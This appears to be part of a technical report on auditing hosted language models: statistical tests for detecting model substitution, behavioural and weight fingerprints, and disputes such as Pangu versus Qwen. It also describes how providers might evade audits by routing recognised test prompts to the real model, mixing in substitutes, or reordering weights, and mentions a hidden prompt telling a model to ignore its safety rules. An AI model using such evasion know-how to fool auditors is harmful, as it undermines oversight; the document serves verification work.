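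The last difficulty is that people can interpret a measurement only if they know what software it stands for, and AI developers often keep that software secret. *Attestable Audits* uses a public program to handle the keys, hashes and signatures, and runs any secret model code in a sandbox inside the TEE. Apple has disclosed much more, including the source code of selected PCC components, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). A developer unwilling to do this could show its code to an auditor, who would publish the approved measurements. Users would have to rely on the auditor's opinion of the code, but they could check for themselves that the server was running it.

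## Testing hosted Llama models from outside

Secure hardware can link an answer to a set of weights only if the provider agrees to use it. Most customers can examine only the answers. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests that compare a hosted model's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) began this line of work in *Model Equality Testing* by auditing companies that serve Meta's Llama models. They tested 31 endpoints, the addresses where a provider serves a particular model, and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights.

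Some or all of the 11 endpoints may still have run the right model, because a hidden system prompt or an unusual sampling setting can change answers as much as a different model can. Much of the later research tries to separate such changes from model substitution, in which a provider secretly serves a different or altered model.

### The audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues collected answers from four Llama models served by nine companies. For comparison, they ran the same models themselves from Meta's files.

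Their main test used 25 prompts, each with 100 characters of Wikipedia text in one of five languages and an instruction to continue the paragraph. They drew 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each side, an average of ten per prompt. For the two smaller models, they also used 20 coding problems and 20 general instructions, with longer answers. They requested a temperature of 1, at which a model picks each token with the probability it has calculated. Testing only the most likely answer would miss changes in the others.

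The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of answers:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)].

Here p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the endpoint, and k measures how similar two answers are. If the reference and the endpoint run the same model with the same settings, answers are on average as similar across the two sets as within them, so the distance is zero. For k, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character. This measure is crude, but a test that counted only identical answers would find almost no matches among long ones.

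In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test typically detected a quantized or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It rarely detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Its power was also lower when it compared characters instead of tokens, as it had to with the real endpoints.

For the real audit, Gao and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, and only if at least five of ten repeated tests agreed. If all 31 endpoints had matched a reference, a 1% rate would have produced about 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance can't explain the 11 endpoints they flagged.

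Perplexity accounted for four of the 11 and Amazon for three. The endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, so passing does not prove that an endpoint runs the original files. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

The results don't show what the flagged providers had changed. Perplexity's answers varied less than those of Meta's weights. When asked several times to continue a passage about a book, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B kept giving the same publisher and year, while those given by Meta's weights varied. A lower temperature could cause this without any change to the weights. Yet the measured distance, 0.03, was about the same as the distance between Llama 3 8B and a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

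### A permutation test by hand

As a small example of how to test whether a distance is too large to be chance, suppose an auditor asks a trusted copy and an endpoint to name a colour ten times each.

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 8 | 2 |
| Endpoint | 3 | 7 |

Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two random answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For the endpoint the figure is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and for one answer from each side it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The distance is therefore

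0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.5.

The auditor now pools all 20 answers, 11 blue and 9 red, and deals them at random into two groups of ten. If both sides run the same model, the real grouping should look like an ordinary deal. Of the 184,756 possible deals, 12,892 give a distance of at least 0.5, so the p-value is about 7%. By the usual 5% standard, the auditor can't reject the claim that the models are the same, even though the two rows look quite different.

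With 20 answers from each side in the same proportions, the p-value falls to about 0.4%. More data makes any real difference easier to detect, whatever its cause. With more prompts and longer answers, a computer tries a random selection of the ways to divide the answers between the two sides instead of all of them.

### Partial substitution

A provider could save money by sending a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising an auditor's odd prompts and sending only those to the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this problem that uses prompts from ordinary conversations and requests only one answer to each.

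The auditor needs the reference model's weights to generate 100 answers locally for every prompt. The auditor then scores each local answer and the endpoint's answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.30. Over many prompts, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 if both sides run the same model and bunch together if they don't. A standard statistical test measures the bunching.

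Zhu and colleagues measured the average power of their test across all shares of substituted traffic, from none to all, with a budget of 100 requests. For 4-bit copies, their test scored 0.64 on a Llama model, 0.59 on a Mistral model and 0.39 on a Gemma model, compared with 0.63, 0.50 and 0.21 for the MMD test. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, neither test scored above 0.09. A host that switched from 16 to 8 bits would therefore probably go undetected, although the hash of every weight file would change.

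The rank test scored highest, at 0.86 to 0.90, when the provider had added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. This matters for safety commitments because the weights in such a case are genuine, so checking their signature would not reveal the prompt.

According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2025 study of the same problem by Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song showed that providers could escape detection by quantizing the model, mixing in a substitute at random, or treating benchmark questions differently. Random mixing can be hard to detect from benchmark scores. If the real model answers 80% of questions correctly, the substitute answers 76%, and the provider sends the substitute a tenth of the traffic, the expected score drops by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.3 points on 1,000 questions.

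Simple comparisons also fail for honest providers, because answers on commercial servers vary from one run to the next. Bruckner notes in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) that Cai and colleagues used this to argue for hardware attestation.

### False accusations of honest providers

A test sensitive enough to find a hidden jailbreak also reacts to harmless prompts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured this on five small open models. They changed only the system message, not the weights, so every rejection was a false positive. The three messages they used were a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens.

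The MMD test wrongly rejected 10 of the 15 combinations, including three of the five models when the message was just a space. The rank test wrongly rejected eight, including all five models with the long prompt. An auditor who relied on either test would have accused many honest providers.

Such changes are common. Wang and colleagues tested 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, by comparing the number of input tokens each endpoint reported with the number their messages should have produced. The counts for 44% of the endpoints did not fit the model's official chat template, and some of these endpoints were adding hidden system prompts. A consistently high count shows that text has been added, but not what it says.

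Formatting can also mislead a test. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected it every time, whereas the rank test rarely did. The service omitted a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test rejected the model only 21% of the time.

Hardware and serving software also have an effect, though it may be small. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of NVIDIA processor and found no significant difference. With the randomness turned off, Bruckner found that 90.4% of his sets of repeated questions produced the same answer every time within a single provider, compared with 84.5% when he pooled providers of the same model.

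Sometimes the provider doesn't know that anything has changed. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had worsened some of Claude's answers in August and early September. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler fault that interfered with the selection of likely next tokens. The last two bugs affected how the servers chose tokens, so the same weights gave different answers. Checking the weight files would have revealed nothing wrong. Testing the answers might have detected the problem, but an auditor would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic had substituted another model.

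Collecting more answers does not solve this. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested honest services that run coding agents, which read, edit and execute code for a user. The providers control many of the settings. When an auditor compared the services only with the default settings, the rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the amount of evidence quadrupled. This is the same problem as in the colour example, except that a new setting rather than a new model caused the difference.

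### One-word answers and tool choices

Testers can reduce false accusations by measuring something that providers' settings barely affect. Bruckner asks for one-word answers to questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", because models don't choose randomly and each has its own biases. In his samples, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. The pattern of answers is a behavioural fingerprint, which can identify a model without access to its weights.

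He put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models on OpenRouter, usually 30 times each, for a total of $34.44. At the acceptance threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. That accuracy is impressive for such short answers but too low to support an accusation, since an auditor testing 100 honest endpoints would wrongly reject about seven.

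The 7.3% figure also comes from favourable conditions, because each genuine comparison used two halves of the same model's sample. When two providers serving the same model were compared, ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result when he writes that these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, because the threshold comes from only the closest pairs. He treats such cases as anomalies, not evidence of fraud, and mentions updated weights and permitted quantization as possible causes.

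Wang and colleagues offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which one it chooses. They randomize the order of the tools and keep their descriptions equally long, so the choice should reflect habits the model learned in training. A full test has 20 situations with 50 requests each.

The tool test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never rejected a model compared with itself. In the experiment with changed system messages, its false positive rate was one in 15. On OpenRouter, it accepted seven of nine endpoints, whereas the MMD test accepted one and the rank test two. This fits the view that hidden prompts cause false rejections in the text-based tests, but accuracy on real endpoints is harder to assess because nobody outside the providers knows which models were running.

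The test can miss partial substitution. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the test detected the change at 60% of requests but not at 50%. A provider could also recognise the test situations and send them to the real model, so auditors have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

### Building permitted settings into the test

Another approach is to decide in advance which settings are acceptable and accuse a provider only if none of them explains its answers. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that an honest change of settings tends to shift all of an endpoint's answers together, whereas partial substitution adds individual answers that look out of place. Their method has three steps:

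1. The auditor runs every answer through the claimed model's weights and measures how surprising its tokens are compared with what the model would expect of its own text.
2. The auditor finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, which absorbs most of the shift caused by settings.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still look very surprising and compares the count with a limit.

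For the second and third steps, each answer has a score

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²),

where s_t is the surprise at token t, H_t is the surprise the model would expect there, and σ_t² is the variance of that surprise. An answer counts as very surprising if z is above 3. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues generated honest answers under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and used the least favourable one. In one set of tests, the limit was seven surprising answers in 200.

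They tested the method on 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest, each serving a Qwen or a Gemma model. None of the endpoints failed more than 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the worst case, the substitute was an earlier release of the same Qwen model, and the method almost always missed it, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

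The list of acceptable configurations has to match how providers actually run their models. Some providers use penalties that discourage a model from repeating words. When Mei and colleagues left these penalties off the list, their method flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits, compared with 3.5% when they included them. Another provider disclosed that it added a system prompt, yet the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

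Allowing more settings also makes a test less sensitive. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated the MMD and rank tests to accept the same configurations, both tests produced no more false positives but missed every case of 10% substitution. The company behind the new method ran this comparison using adapted versions of the older tests, so independent researchers should repeat it. The trade-off is hard to avoid because each permitted setting gives a substitute another configuration to resemble.

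Lu and colleagues make the permitted settings part of the claim. Their "deployment contract" lists six to nine configurations of the model, including its sampling settings, reasoning modes, system prompts and number formats. The auditor tests the service against each configuration g and obtains a p-value p_g. The auditor rejects the claim only if

max(p_1, …, p_m) ≤ 0.05,

where m is the number of configurations on the list. If the p-values for three configurations are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40, the claim stands, because the third configuration explains the evidence.

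All the evidence has to fit the same configuration. A 4-bit model might write code like the real model in one permitted mode and answer direct questions like the real model in another. When each kind of evidence was matched separately to its closest configuration, the test caught such a model only 66.7% of the time. Requiring all the evidence to match one configuration raised this to 100%.

In audits of honest services running Qwen3.5-27B, the list reduced the rate of false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. Across 18 experimental settings, the method kept false accusations within its statistical limit and separated honest services from substitutes almost perfectly on average. It was weakest at detecting blends of a model's weights with those of a closely related model. Its guarantee does not cover a service that switches between permitted configurations during the audit.

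A simple tolerance for small differences would not have worked, because turning off Qwen's reasoning changed its coding behaviour more than quantizing it to 4 bits did. A tolerance wide enough to accept the model with reasoning turned off would also have accepted the quantized model.

The contract is close to a scope list. Lu and colleagues count Qwen's official 8-bit release as permitted and its official 4-bit release as a substitute, a distinction they could not have drawn by measuring the models' answers. They compiled their lists from model cards and other public information. A developer could publish a better list, with the configurations its safety tests covered, so that outsiders would know what to test against. The list would have to be reasonably short, because a developer that permitted every configuration could never fail a test.

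### Closed models

For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't use any test that has to run the model locally.

| Test | Evidence | Needs the weights? | Requests in a typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text of the answers | No, trusted answers are enough | 250 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rank of each answer | Yes | 100 |
| Bruckner | One-word answers | No | 240 |
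| Wang and colleagues | Choice of tools | No | 1,000 |
| Mei and colleagues | Number of surprising answers | Yes | 200 |
| Lu and colleagues | Coding behaviour and direct questions | Only for some evidence | Six coding sessions, plus questions |

The remaining tests can check a reseller by using the developer's own service as the reference. Such checks are worthwhile. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.8% of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity test, including one that sold a small open model as GPT-5. When Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's official service, all nine matched. But these tests can't show whether the developer itself is serving the model described in its system card.

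Some closed models are also unsuitable for certain tests. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before they answer, because his fingerprint depends on the first word a model outputs.

An outsider can still look for changes over time by using an earlier sample from the same service as the reference, as Gao and colleagues point out. An auditor could collect 250 answers on release day and test new answers against them every month. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, so a single alarm would be a reason to ask questions. A genuine alarm would show that the service had changed, but not whether the weights had. This comparison also can't show whether the service matched the tested model on release day.

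An auditor with access to the tested checkpoint could fill that gap. During the safety evaluation, the auditor would collect answers to ordinary-looking prompts in each configuration the developer planned to release, then publish a hash of the sample so that others could later verify its date and contents. After the release, the auditor would send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers, without needing to keep a copy of the weights. Apollo Research, which tested a "near-final" version of Astra, could have used this method to check how close that version was to the final one.

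The developer would see the auditor's prompts on first use and might recognise them later. Lu and colleagues found that, after seeing ten leaked audits, a simple classifier could identify at least 99.6% of further audits made of artificial coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of those made of new, real issues from software projects. Auditors should therefore draw their prompts from real use and keep some in reserve.

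A more cooperative developer could let an auditor watermark the model's output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark for the reasoning summaries that some services show next to an answer. Before deployment, the auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small adapter that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor can later check for the expected pattern using only a summary, the name of the claimed model and the secret key.

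This works without access to the provider's servers. But if a separate system writes the summaries, a valid watermark doesn't show which model wrote the answer. Zhang and colleagues also define a model by its family and size, so the method isn't designed to distinguish two checkpoints of the same model, a distinction that safety commitments often depend on.

### Telling access tiers apart

None of these studies directly compared two access tiers of one model, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but their results suggest that the outcome of such a comparison would depend mostly on which questions the testers asked.

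If the stricter tier only adds classifiers that block dangerous requests, a test that uses harmless questions would probably find no difference between the tiers. Some fingerprinting methods are designed to exclude the effects of safeguards. Bruckner leaves out refusals so that a change to a model's safety layer doesn't alter the model's fingerprint, and the tool test is meant to be insensitive to system prompts. These methods might confirm that two tiers share a model, but they could not show which safeguards a customer has.

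If the tiers have different system prompts, ordinary questions might be enough to tell them apart, since the rank test detected jailbreaking prompts in everyday conversations. Changes to the weights can be harder to detect. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen altered so that it no longer refused requests. They detected it from its coding behaviour alone in only 22.5% of audits with one batch of tasks, but in every audit with four batches.

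The most direct test is to send both tiers requests that only one of them should refuse, and count the refusals. The calculation is the same as in the colour example. If the public tier refuses eight of ten such requests and the vetted tier refuses three, the p-value is 7%. With 20 requests to each tier and the same refusal rates, it is 0.4%. The auditor would need accounts in both tiers and permission to send the requests. Even then, the auditor could not tell from the count whether a refusal came from the model or from a classifier, or whether other customers in the same tier had the same safeguards.

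## The Pangu Pro dispute and the recognition of altered weights

An investigator who has two models' weights can compare them directly instead of comparing the models' answers. Matching hashes show that the files are identical. If someone has rearranged a copy or trained it further, the investigator needs a weight fingerprint, a measurement meant to survive such changes and show that one model derives from another. In July 2025, a little-known group called HonestAGI used one to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied the accusation, and researchers still classed the model's origin as unclear in 2026.

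### HonestAGI's evidence

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The 72-billion-parameter model uses a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which sends each token through only some of its many sub-networks. On 4 July, HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had copied a smaller, ordinary model into an MoE design and continued training. The paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025) describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

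The statistic uses the attention part of each layer, where a model determines which earlier tokens to draw on. Attention has four main weight matrices: query, key, value and output. For each type of matrix M and each layer l, Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of all the weights:

σ_l = std(M_l).

This gives a curve with one number per layer. They subtracted each curve's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so that only its shape remained, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. If one model had fewer layers, they stretched its curve to match the length of the other.

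The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most correlations among the twelve models tested were between 0.3 and 0.7, and those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The curves for Pangu's and Qwen's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, also looked very similar.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had developed and trained the model independently on Huawei's Ascend chips. HonestAGI had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. According to Yicai Global, Huawei said it had followed the relevant standards when referencing other open-source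 code. That could explain the notice, since a company can reuse code to run a model without copying the model's weights. By the time The Decoder covered the denial, HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

### What a correlation of 0.927 shows

The statistic does not compare individual weights. Randomly shuffling the numbers in a matrix would change what it computes but leave its standard deviation the same. Two models could therefore have perfectly correlated standard deviations even if none of their individual weights matched.

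Smooth curves can also correlate strongly by coincidence. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise. A curve with one point per layer has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so it provides less independent evidence than a reader might expect from a model with billions of weights.

Yoon and colleagues answer this objection partly by showing that other models' curves don't match nearly as well. But they give no false-positive rate, and their sample of twelve models, or 66 pairs, was small. Even if the models in each of the 65 pairs other than Pangu and Qwen were unrelated, and the pairs could count as separate trials, finding no correlation as high among them would show only that the false-positive rate was probably below about 4.5%.

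Later evidence is more favorable to the method. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested it on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known origins. At a 1% false-positive rate, the statistic identified 99.2% of the related pairs. But the benchmark lacks models that developers have pruned or enlarged, and HonestAGI's claim was about an enlarged one. HonestAGI did check one known case of enlargement, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and the curves stayed similar.

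The correlation therefore makes a common origin more likely but doesn't prove it. Nor does it support the paper's claims about Huawei's motives, or its suggestion that the model's core contributors probably knew of misconduct. Huawei's denial isn't proof either. Training logs and early checkpoints would be much better evidence, because a model trained from scratch should have records going back to its initial random weights.

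### Solar Open and a misleading similarity

In January 2026, a similar accusation in South Korea collapsed within days. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that he found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer. Upstage was one of five teams in a government-funded project to build independent Korean models, and one team was about to be eliminated.

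Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the company had trained the model from scratch. He called the similarity a statistical illusion and noted that the similar parameters made up about 0.0004% of the model, according to Asia Business Daily. In a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 400,000 parameters, which would be more than enough to identify a shared origin if they were distinctive.

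The better objection is that cosine similarity suits these parameters badly. Developers usually start them all at 1, and they tend to stay positive during training. Suppose one model has the values (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and another has (0.9, 1.0, 1.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although their correlation is −0.5, meaning that one tends to be low where the other is high. For two long, unrelated lists with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected cosine similarity is about

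μ² / (μ² + σ²).

If the values typically vary by 18% around their mean, this is 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or about 97%. Two models with nothing in common might therefore score 96.8%.

*South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that Upstage held a public verification meeting and that the dispute ended with an apology and technical verification. Ko's claim was probably a false positive. HonestAGI's statistic doesn't have the same flaw, because it subtracts the mean before comparing the curves. HonestAGI also avoided LayerNorm parameters because it considered them easy to manipulate.

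Borrowed code also caused confusion in the Solar Open case. Digital Today reported that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to help others run the model, and that it corrected the licence notice to credit the source.

### Different weights, same outputs

A fingerprint has to ignore changes that make no difference to the model. Consider a small network with one hidden layer,

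y = W2 f(W1 x),

where x is the input, W1 and W2 are weight matrices, and f applies the same function to each hidden unit separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Replace W1 with PW1 and W2 with W2Pᵀ, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P and undoes the reordering. Because f treats each unit separately, f(Pz) = Pf(z), so

W2Pᵀ f(PW1 x) = W2PᵀP f(W1 x) = W2 f(W1 x).

The output is the same for every input.

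For example, let f replace negative numbers with zero, let the rows of W1 be (1, 2) and (3, −1), and let W2 be (2, 5). The input (1, 1) gives hidden values of 3 and 2, and an output of 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 16. Swapping the two rows of W1 and the two entries of W2 gives hidden values of 2 and 3, but the output is still 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16.

The reordered matrices contain the same numbers in different places, so the hash of every file or tensor that holds them changes. Adding numbers in a different order can also cause tiny rounding differences in the output. A layer with 10,000 hidden units has more than 10^35,000 possible orderings, so an investigator can't hash them all in advance.

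Scaling works in a similar way. Many language models use an "up" matrix to compute one set of hidden values, multiply it by a second set, and pass the result to a "down" matrix. Doubling one row of the up matrix and halving the matching column of the down matrix leaves the output unchanged. Zhang and Goldstein show that one can also rotate the internal coordinates of a whole model, provided every layer uses the same rotation.

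Most real descendants do behave differently from their ancestors, and each kind of change leaves different evidence:

- **Fine-tuning** changes many weights, but usually leaves them close enough to the originals for a test to recognise.
- **Merging** combines the weights of several models, for example W = 0.5A + 0.5B, so the result has more than one parent. Developers can also splice layers from one model into another.
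- **Pruning** removes layers, hidden units or both. Removing hidden units also changes the dimensions of the matrices, so an investigator can't compare them number by number.
- **Distillation** copies a model's behaviour and need not copy any weights at all.

### Invariant measurements and internal representations

One family of methods measures something that output-preserving changes can't alter. HuRef, a method from 2024, multiplies certain weight matrices together and compares the products. In attention, for instance, the query and key matrices affect the result through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If someone rotates both matrices with R, then

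(W_Q R)(W_K R)ᵀ = W_Q R Rᵀ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing.

HuRef's result also depends on which tokens the investigator uses. *SELF* (2025) showed that a dishonest accuser could choose inputs that made an unrelated Qwen model look very similar to Llama 2 7B, without changing either model's weights. SELF's own method needs no inputs, because it uses singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches space. An accuser who uses a test that depends on inputs should at least have to fix them before seeing the suspect model.

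A second family of methods feeds the same text to both models and compares their internal activations, the numbers passing between layers. REEF checks whether the inputs sit in similar positions relative to one another in both models, which works even if the models' layers differ in size. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how attention shifts when a text contains a contradiction. In its pilot study, attention shifted in similar ways in models derived from Llama 2 7B, but differently in Qwen2.5-7B.

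Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods with their own, MDIR, on LeaFBench.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal activations | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94.3% |
| HonestAGI's statistic | Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Alignment of the token embeddings | 100% |

MDIR's developers ran this comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about two false matches in a search through 200 unrelated models.

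### Independence tests

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, base a test on the arbitrary order of hidden units. They measure how similar two models' weights are, then repeat the measurement after each of many random reorderings of one model's hidden units. If the models started from separate random weights, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one. If one model descends from the other, each hidden unit still resembles the unit in the same position in the other model, so the original order matches far better.

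With T random reorderings, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of reorderings that match at least as well) / (T + 1).

If none of 99 reorderings does as well as the original order, the p-value is 1/100. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also developed faster tests that can give much smaller p-values. The investigator sets the false-positive rate by choosing the p-value threshold, provided the training method treated all hidden units alike, as common methods do.

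The researchers tested 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the related models was Llemma, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2 70B.

Someone could defeat this version by reordering the hidden units of a copy. To handle that case, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues match the two models' hidden units twice, once with each of the two matrices whose results the model multiplies together. Any reordering has to affect both matrices equally, so the two matchings still agree in a disguised copy. The matching test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be. It also still recognised a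 descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 feed-forward layers from scratch.

The test can examine parts of a model separately, which helps detect pruning and splicing. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make Llama 3.2 3B. It also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with a different architecture, probably shared its embedding layer and some attention matrices with Mistral 7B.

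MDIR compares token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. It finds the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's, then measures how closely that rotation resembles a simple reordering. If n is the length of each list and c is the measure of agreement, the p-value is at most about

n! × e^(−c²/2).

The factor n! is a penalty for searching through every possible ordering.

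Zhang and Goldstein tested this on a small Qwen model after replacing its tokenizer and erasing its embeddings. The model had n = 896, so n! was about 10^2,258. After 1.6 billion tokens of further training, c was 94.5, which made the second factor about 10^−1,939. The product was far above 1, so the test gave no evidence of a relationship. After 12 billion tokens, c had risen to 325.9 and the p-value had fallen to about 10^−20,806. The new embeddings had realigned with the old ones, presumably because the inherited layers were still adapted to the old coordinates. This matters for cases like Pangu, which uses a different tokenizer from Qwen.

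Such tiny p-values rule out coincidence under the test's assumptions, but they don't rule out every innocent explanation. Both models may descend from a third that their developers were free to use. Two models also count as related if they started from the same random weights, even if neither developer copied the other's trained model. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that traces of the random starting weights persisted throughout training, and that models with different starting weights didn't come to match when trained on identical data in the same order.

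People who want to hide a model's origin can combine several changes with further training, and no test covers every combination. Crudely damaging the weights doesn't work well, though. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the typical embedding weight to Llama 3.2 3B, its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, about the level of guessing, but MDIR's measure of agreement stayed above 99% of its maximum.

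Distillation is a more basic limit on comparing weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights, so an investigator looking for distillation has to rely on the models' outputs. But *DistDNA* (2026), which fingerprints models by their outputs, warns that similar responses alone can't establish that someone copied weights. The risk of a false accusation is greatest when the true source isn't among the models compared.

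### Fingerprints planted in training

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before releasing a model. It can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, or train it on text from a watermarked model so that it slightly favours certain words. The developer can later look for either pattern in a suspect model's answers without access to its weights.

Unusual training data can have the same effect by accident. Zhang and Goldstein mention a 2024 case in which people suspected that Llama3-V had copied another model, MiniCPM. The test questions were rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones, and an unrelated model would be unlikely to know the corresponding modern characters.

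Planted fingerprints have to survive any changes the next user makes to the model. Yoon and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing schemes struggled to withstand long further training, though they were promoting a rival method. Ordinary deployment changes seem less harmful. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) tested fingerprints in a small Qwen model and found that changing the temperature or using FP8 weights barely affected the scores. One variant scored 51.5 normally and 51.9 in FP8.

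A fingerprint test also has to come back negative on models that don't have the fingerprint. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports a control test of a method called SCW on three models with no fingerprint, using 1,000 general instructions from outside the fingerprint's domain. The p-values were 0.039, 0.014 and 0.887, so two models would have been false positives at a 5% threshold and none at 1%. Three models are too few to estimate a false positive rate, but the result is a good reason to test models without the fingerprint before accusing anyone.

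The p-value also depends on the test settings. In the same control test, a fingerprinted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a p-value of 0.027 by default and 0.00008 with a system prompt asking it to reason step by step. An investigator would need to calibrate the threshold under the settings that the suspect service uses.

### Whether a descendant is covered

Suppose a developer's safety commitments cover checkpoint A, and a model whose hash doesn't match A's appears on a download site. An auditor who has A's weights could run an independence test on the two models. A tiny p-value would be strong evidence that they were related. If the developer had never released A or any of its relatives, the result would suggest that someone had stolen or leaked the weights, which would bear directly on a promise to keep them secure.

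A match might not show that A itself was the source. Zhang and Goldstein say that MDIR can't yet work out family trees, such as which of two related models is closer to a third. All the checkpoints from one training run are related, so the found model could have come from an earlier checkpoint that the developer never listed. The test is also symmetrical, so an auditor needs dates or other records to tell which model came first.

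The same tests could help an auditor search a developer's storage for unlisted copies. Tensor hashes miss a copy if further training has changed every tensor, but an independence test could still detect it. MDIR needs only one pair of matrices at a time and doesn't run the models, so a large search seems practical. The auditor would still have to find the files first, and the developer would have to provide the covered weights for comparison.

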